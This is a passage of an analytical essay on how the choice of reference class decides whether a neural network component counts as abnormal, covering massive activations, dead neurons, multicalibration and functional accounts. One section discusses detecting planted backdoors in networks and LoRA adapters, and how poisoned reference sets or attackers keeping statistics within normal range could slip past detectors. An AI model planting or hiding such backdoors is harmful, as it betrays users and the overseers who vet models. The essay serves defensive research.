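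A standard from outside the class does distinguish the clusters. The Qwen copies near 0% are defective if the developers wanted a model that could answer multiple-choice questions. The runs that use the crude question rule are defective if the goal is correct English, although they fit every question in their training data. A defender of Boorse could reply that a biologist can recognize both sexes as sound designs from their survival and reproduction, without consulting anyone's preferences. For networks, somebody has to name the goal first, but whether a cluster meets that goal is then a factual matter.

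### Certifying the clean networks

Security researchers face a hidden fault when they screen networks for backdoors. A backdoor is behavior that someone has planted in a network to appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. The network otherwise behaves normally, so ordinary tests rarely reveal the backdoor.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of a US government research program that began in 2020. Its teams developed two main designs. One is weight analysis, which starts with a collection of clean and backdoored networks. It calculates summaries of each network's weights, such as their average and spread, and trains a classifier on them to separate the two groups. Simple summaries don't depend on the order of the neurons, so nobody has to match neurons across networks.

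One weight-analysis detector had an AUC between 0.72 and 0.99 in seven rounds of testing. AUC is the probability that a detector ranks a random poisoned network above a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. Results varied even within one field, with AUCs of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.72 in three rounds on networks that detect malicious software. The method worked best on small networks with a good reference set. Large networks have more room to hide a backdoor, and they have more features to measure, so the classifier needs more training examples.

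*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to LoRA adapters, which are small sets of weight changes that people share to customize a language model. The researchers trained 400 benign and 100 poisoned adapters for each of three model families, described each adapter with 20 numbers, and trained a classifier on most of the adapters. For each family, the classifier correctly sorted all 50 benign and all 50 poisoned adapters in a separate test set.

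This is a strong result, but zero false alarms among 50 benign adapters is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 6%, or up to about 600 false alarms in a collection of 10,000 benign adapters.

The signs of a backdoor may also depend on how the researchers built their examples. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that simple measures of the size of the weight changes perfectly separated its clean and backdoored adapters. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that size was the least useful kind of measure, with an average AUC between 0.57 and 0.65 when used alone. One study combined measurements from 196 parts of the network and the other examined a single layer, which may explain the difference. Either way, a detector that works perfectly on adapters from one laboratory may not work on adapters from elsewhere.

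Researchers made the examples for all of these studies, so they knew which ones were clean. A company that downloads networks from the internet doesn't know which are clean. If it treats them all as clean, any backdoored ones will move the mean and widen the spread. Suppose a statistic averages 0 in clean networks and 6 in backdoored ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group.

| Share of the reference class that has the backdoor | Mean | Standard deviation | Anomaly score of a new network at 6 |
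|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| 5% | 0.3 | 1.6 | 3.5 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 2.6 | 1.8 |

When a fifth of the class has the backdoor, a new network with the same backdoor passes.

Statisticians can partly correct for bad members without identifying them by replacing the mean with the median, and the standard deviation with a measure based on the typical distance from the median. With 20% of the class backdoored, the new network then scores about 4.1 and no longer passes. But this works only if most members are sound and the faulty ones stand out on the chosen statistic. It would also flag a rare but sound design as faulty.

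### Faults that nobody planted

The program's other main design, trigger inversion, searches a network for an input that would set off a backdoor. Reese and colleagues write that it was arguably the more successful approach in the competitions, especially as the networks grew larger. It may seem to avoid the need for clean examples, since it searches within a single network.

But the program found that ordinary networks develop similar weaknesses by themselves. For example, a network trained on pictures of cows in fields may learn to associate cows with grass. An attacker can exploit such a "natural Trojan" much like a planted one. To decide whether a trigger is evidence of tampering, an investigator would need to know how often such triggers occur in untampered networks, which again requires a reference class.

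Werkhoven answers the charge of circularity by separating a definition's meaning from the reasons for adopting it. This answer works well for planted backdoors. A reader can understand "unusual compared with these 400 adapters" without knowing which other adapters are poisoned, and the known backdoors then provide a reason for choosing those adapters and that cut-off. This reason is arguably better than its medical counterpart, which relies on doctors' agreement about which conditions are diseases, because the researchers planted the faults themselves.

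However, the known cases may be a poor guide to new ones. Unlike a disease, which doesn't change to avoid a diagnostic cut-off, an attacker who knows how a detector works can try to keep a poisoned network's statistics within the normal range. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume that attackers won't do this.

Werkhoven's answer does not help with a fault that nobody has recognized. A certificate that a network is clean usually means only that nobody is known to have planted anything in it. Suppose a company certifies 100 image networks in this sense, and 90 of them recognize cows mainly by the grass. In those 90, a component that responds to grass contributes 0.50 to the answer "cow". In the other 10 it contributes 0.10. The class has a mean of 0.46 and a standard deviation of 0.12. The component therefore scores +0.3 in the 90 faulty networks and −3 in the 10 sound ones, so the detector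 flags only the sound networks.

Using the median would make this worse, and adding more networks trained on similar pictures wouldn't help, because they would have the same fault. Dividing the class would separate the 90 from the 10 but wouldn't show which group had the fault. Somebody could find out by testing the networks on pictures of cows on a beach, and could then rebuild the class from the 10 that passed, but they would first have to suspect that the background mattered.

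## Where the classes disagree and whether they can be combined

Reference classes can give conflicting results for a component even when none of them contains a hidden fault or a second design. Suppose a researcher rescales activations so that different networks are comparable, then flags any value more than three standard deviations from the mean. After rescaling, a component has an activation of 6.0 on one input.

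| Reference class | Mean | Standard deviation | Anomaly score | Result with a cut at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training inputs | 1 | 1 | 5 | flagged |
| Runs with other seeds | 2 | 2 | 2 | passes |
| Related checkpoints | 5.5 | 0.1 | 5 | flagged |
| Other architectures | 4 | 4 | 0.5 | passes |

The score against the training inputs means the component seldom responds this strongly. The score against other seeds means a 6 is unremarkable, because matching components in other runs vary so much on this input. The activation is only 0.5 above the usual value of 5.5 among related checkpoints, but that is five times the usual spread. The comparison with other architectures is barely informative, because any value from −8 to 16 would count as normal.

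All four results can be true together, and they conflict only if someone calls the activation "abnormal" without naming the class. Perhaps the input is of a rare kind that makes such components respond strongly, and the latest fine-tuning strengthened this component's response a little. An engineer checking the effects of that fine-tuning should look into the shift, but one who wants to know whether the original training run went wrong can probably leave it alone, since it is only a quarter of the standard deviation between seeds.

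### Massive activations

Researchers often make a fifth comparison, between a component and the other parts of the same network on the same input. This needs only one network and one input, but the parts may do different jobs.

In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that a few of the activations passed from one layer to the next are far larger than the others at the same layer. In LLaMA2-7B, a language model from Meta, a short text produces about 40,000 activations at a given layer, with a median size of about 0.2. At most four of these are extreme, and the largest is about 2,600. They call an activation massive if its size is above 100 and at least roughly 1,000 times the median.

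The same activation is ordinary compared with its own values on other inputs. Over 100 texts, the largest activation averaged 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141. The value of 2,622 reported for this model is therefore about 0.5 standard deviations above the mean across inputs, although it is about 13,000 times the median activation.

When Sun, Chen and colleagues set the four massive activations to zero at the layer where they first appear, average accuracy on five tests fell from 69% to 37%. Setting the same number of median-sized activations to zero did not lower accuracy. Replacing the massive activations with their means did not lower it either, so they seem to act as constants added to the model's calculations. They draw attention to tokens that carry little information, such as the first token or a full stop, and those tokens then contribute nearly the same amount to every output.

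But a model doesn't need massive activations if its design supplies the constants another way. When Sun, Chen and colleagues trained a GPT-2 with built-in constants for its attention heads, it performed as well as the standard version and had no massive activations.

In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) repeated the zeroing test on many more models and got very mixed results. For some of these models, the table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token.

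| Model | Perplexity | Perplexity after zeroing |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | about 26 million |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 110 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 |
| OLMo-7B (2024) | 7.14 | 15,550 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 5.76 | none found |

Zeroing massive activations ruined LLaMA-2 and Mistral but hardly affected Phi-4. The effect varied even within Gemma 3, where zeroing raised the perplexity of the 4-billion-weight version from 6.9 to 172, and that of the 12-billion version only from 5.49 to 5.52. Owen and colleagues found no clear sign that separates the harmful cases from the harmless ones, so a researcher who knows only that an activation is massive can't tell what removing it would do. OLMo-2-7B is the unusual model in this table because it has no massive activations, but it still predicts text well.

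The location of the massive activations also depends on the input format. *House of Cards* (2024) reports that in Mistral-7B they appear at the first full stop when the text begins with an ordinary word. If a special start marker comes first, they appear at the marker instead. A researcher who recorded the full stop's activations with one format and tested with the other would get a large anomaly score from a healthy model.

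*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that massive activations emerge abruptly within one layer. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces them to a single number in the input to one block of the network. The block produces massive activations once that number passes a certain level. That number's position is fixed within a model but differs between models, so anyone comparing models has to match these positions by their role.

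The best evidence on how the training recipe affects them comes from Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*. They trained language models with 7 billion weights from scratch and changed one part of the recipe at a time. The largest activation in their standard model was 3,818. Their figures allow a comparison with two real reference classes:

- Nine runs kept the architecture but changed a training setting, such as the learning rate or the amount of text. Their largest activations average 3,542 with a standard deviation of 3,349, so the standard model scores +0.1.
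- Three runs changed the normalization, the step that rescales activations between layers. Their largest activations were 92, 153 and 520, with a mean of 255 and a standard deviation of 231. The standard model scores about +15.

The three runs with changed normalization predicted text slightly better than the standard model. Massive activations are therefore typical of the standard design but very unusual among close alternatives that work just as well.

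These scores are rough. One of the nine runs left out weight decay, which keeps weights small, and its largest activation was 12,275. Without that run, the standard model scores +1.8 instead of +0.1. Sun, Canziani and colleagues also report a single figure for each recipe, so chance differences between seeds may explain part of the spread.

Comparing attention heads within one network raises the same problem. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) sorted heads by the tokens they attend to. In Pythia 410M and several larger models, at least 70% of heads attended mainly to the first token, so a head that carries out a recognizable task is the exception. Xu also trained a small model to recall a code word from earlier in a text. Removing four heads cut its accuracy from about 96% to 20%, while removing four others from the same layer had no effect. Models trained from five more seeds learned the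 task with different heads. The four heads needed for the task are therefore unusual within their network and, in their positions, unusual among networks trained with the same recipe.

### Neurons that never fire

Massive activations are rare within a network, yet many models depend on them. Silent neurons can be very common and of no use.

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for neurons that never fire in OPT, a family of Meta models with 125 million to 66 billion weights. OPT's neurons use the ReLU function, which turns every negative value into zero, so each neuron either fires or is exactly zero. In some layers in the first half of the largest model, more than 70% of the neurons stayed at zero on over 20 million tokens of varied text. Every neuron in the second half fired at least once. Smaller models had fewer neurons that never fired.

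A silent neuron is ordinary in an early layer of the largest OPT model, but it would be the only one in a late layer. A researcher who pooled all the layers would miss this difference.

A neuron that never fires on 20 million tokens may not be dead. If tokens were independent draws, that result would be compatible with a firing rate as high as 1 token in 7 million, and Voita and colleagues acknowledge that such neurons may respond to very rare patterns. Inactivity on a single input is much weaker evidence that a neuron is dead. *Sharing Matters* (2024) finds that fewer than 10% of the neurons inactive on one example stay inactive on all the examples of a task.

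These figures don't carry over directly to current models. According to *Prox* (2026), gated neurons have largely replaced ReLU. A gated neuron multiplies two numbers, one of which has passed through a smooth curve, so its output is hardly ever exactly zero. A researcher could count small or negative values as not firing, but negative values can affect what the model does. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) describes a neuron whose function depends on them. In *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025), blocking only the negative inputs to the activation function in a small group of neurons harmed the models' grammar far more than doing the same to random neurons. Before choosing a reference class for a gated neuron, a researcher has to decide what would count as never firing.

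In *Aurora*, Dewulf, Pai and colleagues (2026) instead call a neuron dead if, throughout training, it receives little signal about how to improve and its weights barely change. They found that Muon, a popular method for updating weights, can cause this. It sometimes gives a neuron very small updates, the neuron then contributes little, and its next updates are small again. They found such neurons in the early layers of published models trained with Muon, but none in models' fine-grained experts, small sub-networks that a model uses only for some tokens.

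Aurora, a replacement for Muon, prevented neuron death in all the reported experiments. A model with 1.1 billion weights scored 9.1 points higher on a general-knowledge test when trained with Aurora than with Muon. Aurora also changes the updates to other neurons, so the neurons it keeps alive may not account for the whole gain. But the result suggests that dead neurons were wasting capacity in networks where they were statistically normal.

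Other developers deliberately make neurons inactive. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) adds a penalty for activity during training, because a network with fewer active neurons can run faster. At the recommended penalty strength, more than 30% of neurons never fired during a training step of about a million tokens. The paper's preliminary results suggest that having fewer dead neurons would improve these models too, so the penalty may deactivate more neurons than the developers want.

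The stage of training also matters. *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers* (2024) finds that a neuron that is silent very early in training can start firing again. A little later, silence is strong evidence that the network will never use the neuron and that removing it would do no harm.

### Voting among the classes

A researcher might hope to avoid choosing by testing a component against all four classes. Suppose that each test wrongly flags 5% of healthy components and that the tests are independent. The chance of a false alarm is then

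flagged by at least one test: 1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 18.5%

flagged by all four tests: 0.05⁴ ≈ 0.0006%

Flagging a component when any of the four tests finds it abnormal would swamp the researcher with false alarms. Flagging it only when all four do would almost eliminate false alarms but miss most faults. If each test independently detects a real fault half the time, all four detect it only 6% of the time.

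The tests aren't independent, because all four use the same x. If a measurement error makes x too high, all four anomaly scores rise. The classes are also related, because networks from other seeds learned from the same data as the network under study, and related checkpoints inherited many of the same weights. If the tests agreed completely, the false-alarm rates for "any" and "all" would both be 5%. With partial agreement, the rate for "any" lies between 5% and 18.5%, and the rate for "all" between 0.0006% and 5%. The researcher can keep the "any" rate at or below 5%, however the tests are related, by letting each test flag only 1.25% of healthy components, but each test then misses more faults.

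A harder problem is that counting false alarms requires knowing which class the component should resemble. An instruction-tuned model differs from base models by design, so a test against base models that flags this real difference wrongly suggests that the model is faulty.

Averaging the scores doesn't help either. In the invented example, the four scores average 3.1, just above the cut. If the researcher adds a fifth class of runs with a slightly different learning rate, and the component scores 2 against it, the average falls to 2.9 and the component passes. Dividing a class in two also doubles its weight in the average. Doctors don't average T-scores and Z-scores, which suit different patients. A majority vote would fail in this example because the four classes split two against two.

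### Reichenbach's rule

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist, a rule that Placani and Broadhead (2021) discuss in *Risk and Blameworthiness by Degree*. To estimate the chance that the former figure skater Tonya Harding will die by age 60, an insurer could use the death rate of Americans, women, former skaters or smokers. An insurer following the rule would choose American women who smoke over Americans in general, because the narrower class takes more of the facts about her into account.

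Placani and Broadhead list several objections to the rule. The word "reliable" is vague. The narrow class depends on which wider class the statistician started with and the order in which they divided it. The economist John Maynard Keynes also pointed out that the rule can exclude relevant facts on which nobody has collected statistics. For example, if Harding's hobby were riding on the outside of moving cars, her risk of dying would be higher, but an insurer has no death rate for women who do that.

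The most serious objection for networks is that two equally narrow classes can give different answers. Wroński (2020), in *Objective consequentialism and the plurality of chances*, gives the example of a well-educated white woman of 35 who lives in Boston and is choosing between two drugs. Drug A may work better among well-educated white women in Boston, and drug B among well-educated white women under 40. If nobody has data on people who belong to both groups, the rule doesn't determine which group to use.

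This conflict is built into the grid of networks and inputs, because a component's row and column share only the cell under study and neither contains the other. Narrowing both classes until they agree would leave only that cell's value, with no spread to compare it with. In the invented example, the component scores 5 against the training inputs and 2 against the other seeds, even if the researcher has excellent records for both.

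Reichenbach also wanted to predict events, whereas a standard of normal function has to be able to count some events as bad. The better a class predicts a fault, the more normal the fault looks within it. For example, other heavy drinkers are the best class for predicting the state of a heavy drinker's liver, but comparing the liver with theirs hides the damage.

Alan Hájek argues, as Wroński reports, that these difficulties affect every account of probability, not only Reichenbach's view that a probability is a frequency in a class. People expect an event to have one probability, but they find several, each conditional on a different description, and no description is plainly the right one.

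Placani and Broadhead think that a subjective account, which treats a probability as a person's degree of belief, can avoid the reference class problem. Such an account lets a researcher hold one degree of belief that a component is faulty, but a researcher who forms that belief from records still has to decide how much weight to give the row and the column. Wroński describes "the probability that X" as having no definite value until someone specifies what it is relative to. This seems right for the anomaly score as well, because z has no value until someone specifies R.

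### Forecasts that fit many groups at once

Computer scientists have found a way to make one forecast agree with the records of many classes. A forecast is calibrated if events it gives a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. In 2018, Hébert-Johnson and co-authors introduced multicalibration, which requires this to hold within every group on a list, even when the groups overlap.

Suppose p is the forecast probability that a component fires on an input, and y is 1 if it fires and 0 if it doesn't. For every group g on the list and every forecast value v, the average of y − p over the inputs in g with p = v has to be close to zero. An algorithm can start from any forecast and look for a group and value where this average is too far from zero. It then shifts the forecast for those inputs and searches again. Each shift lowers the mean squared error, which can't fall below zero, so the search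 eventually ends.

Suppose the component fires on 60% of Python programs and on 10% of long inputs. A researcher with a long Python program has two conflicting frequencies. A multicalibrated forecast might give this program a probability of 35%. The component fires on about 35% of the Python programs with that forecast and about 35% of the long inputs with that forecast, so the researcher no longer has to choose between 60% and 10%. With enough data, the method could also resolve the conflict for Wroński's patient.

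A multicalibrated forecast can still be wrong for groups that aren't on the list. Suppose a set of inputs is divided equally among long Python programs, short Python programs, other long inputs and other short inputs. The component fires on 70% of the long programs, 30% of the short programs, 30% of the other long inputs and 70% of the other short inputs. It fires on half of all Python programs and half of all long inputs, so a forecast of 50% for every input is multicalibrated for those two groups. But that forecast is 20 percentage points too low for long Python programs. Adding them to the list would correct the error, but someone has to think of adding them. The list can be enormous, and can even include every group that a simple program can pick out, but it can't include every possible group, because many of those consist of a single input.

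A similar limit applies when statisticians give a range instead of a probability. A researcher can use a large record of activations to calculate a range that will contain the next value 95% of the time. The method doesn't assume a bell curve, but it does require the next input to come from the same source as the record. The 95% is also an average over inputs. If code makes up 1% of them, the range could contain 96% of the values on other text and none of the values on code, and still contain 95% overall.

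Without further assumptions, a method can give the guarantee for each individual input only if its ranges are too wide to be useful. A rare input may never have appeared in the record, leaving no data on how the component behaves on it.

Requiring coverage only in groups above a minimum size doesn't help much. Suppose a researcher wants 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 1% of the inputs, without listing the groups. A range that misses only 0.05% of all values would work, because even if every miss fell in a single group containing 1% of the inputs, the range would still cover 95% of that group. But such a range is very wide, and Barber and co-authors proved in 2021 that, without further assumptions, no method can do much better. If the researcher names a few groups in advance, much narrower ranges are enough.

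Both methods solve a prediction problem, and they can accurately predict a failure. If the list includes harmful requests that contain the string that disables the earlier safety component, a multicalibrated forecast will correctly give silence a probability of about 97%, even though silence here means the component is failing.

### What training selected a component for

A different response is to define a component's function by what it was selected for, rather than by what components usually do. Many philosophers of biology say that the function of a heart is whatever past hearts did that led natural selection to preserve them. A heart that can't pump is then defective even if most hearts can't pump either. Goldstein and Levinstein's account of network functions applies this idea to training, with the reduction of loss in place of natural selection. On this account, a component malfunctions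 if it no longer does what training selected it for.

This gives sensible results for the cases above. Massive activations count as functional in LLaMA-2, however rare they are within the network, because its predictions collapse without them. Neurons that died under Muon fell silent because the optimizer gave them small updates, not because their silence reduced the loss, so silence isn't their function. A weak date-recognizing head inherited by every sibling checkpoint would be defective in all of them if training had rewarded strong date recognition.

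The proposal works poorly for faults that training rewards. The component that recognizes cows by the grass reduces the loss, so it is doing what training selected it for. A planted backdoor also reduces the loss on the poisoned examples. Calling the backdoor a malfunction requires judging that those examples shouldn't count as part of training.

Even with honest data, someone has to decide which part of training counts. Suppose a component helps a language model predict insults in web text. During pretraining, removing it would have raised the loss by 0.020 on average. Post-training then teaches the model to be polite, and during that stage removing the component would have lowered the loss by 0.005. If post-training is 1% of all training steps, the component's average contribution over the whole history is

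0.99 × 0.020 − 0.01 × 0.005 ≈ 0.020

If we count the component's whole training history, its function is to produce insults and a polite answer might be a sign of malfunction, whereas if we count only post-training, the insults are the malfunction. The same question arises about a penguin's wings, which earlier generations used for flying and recent ones for swimming. Biologists can reasonably favor recent selection because it explains why the wings still exist. But when post-training hasn't yet removed a component, it explains why the component is weakening, while pretraining explains why it exists.

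The result can also depend on which part of a single training stage is used as the history. A researcher who identifies an induction head's function from early training will call its later weakness a decline, while one who looks only at the final steps may conclude that the head has no function and so has not declined.

The philosopher Marcin Rabiza, in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2026), treats a component's function as its role in the mechanism that produces a behavior, regardless of the component's history. One of Rabiza's examples is a curve-detecting circuit in an image network. A researcher can establish this role by experimenting on the finished network, but the role depends on which behavior the researcher is explaining. A backdoor component has a clear role in producing the attacker's output, and it counts as an obstacle only when the researcher is explaining how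 the network gives correct answers.

Selection history has one advantage over frequency in that a fault can still count as a fault however common it becomes. To use selection history, a developer has to decide whether the pretraining corpus or the later conversations set the standard. A researcher who chooses training inputs as the reference class faces the same decision.
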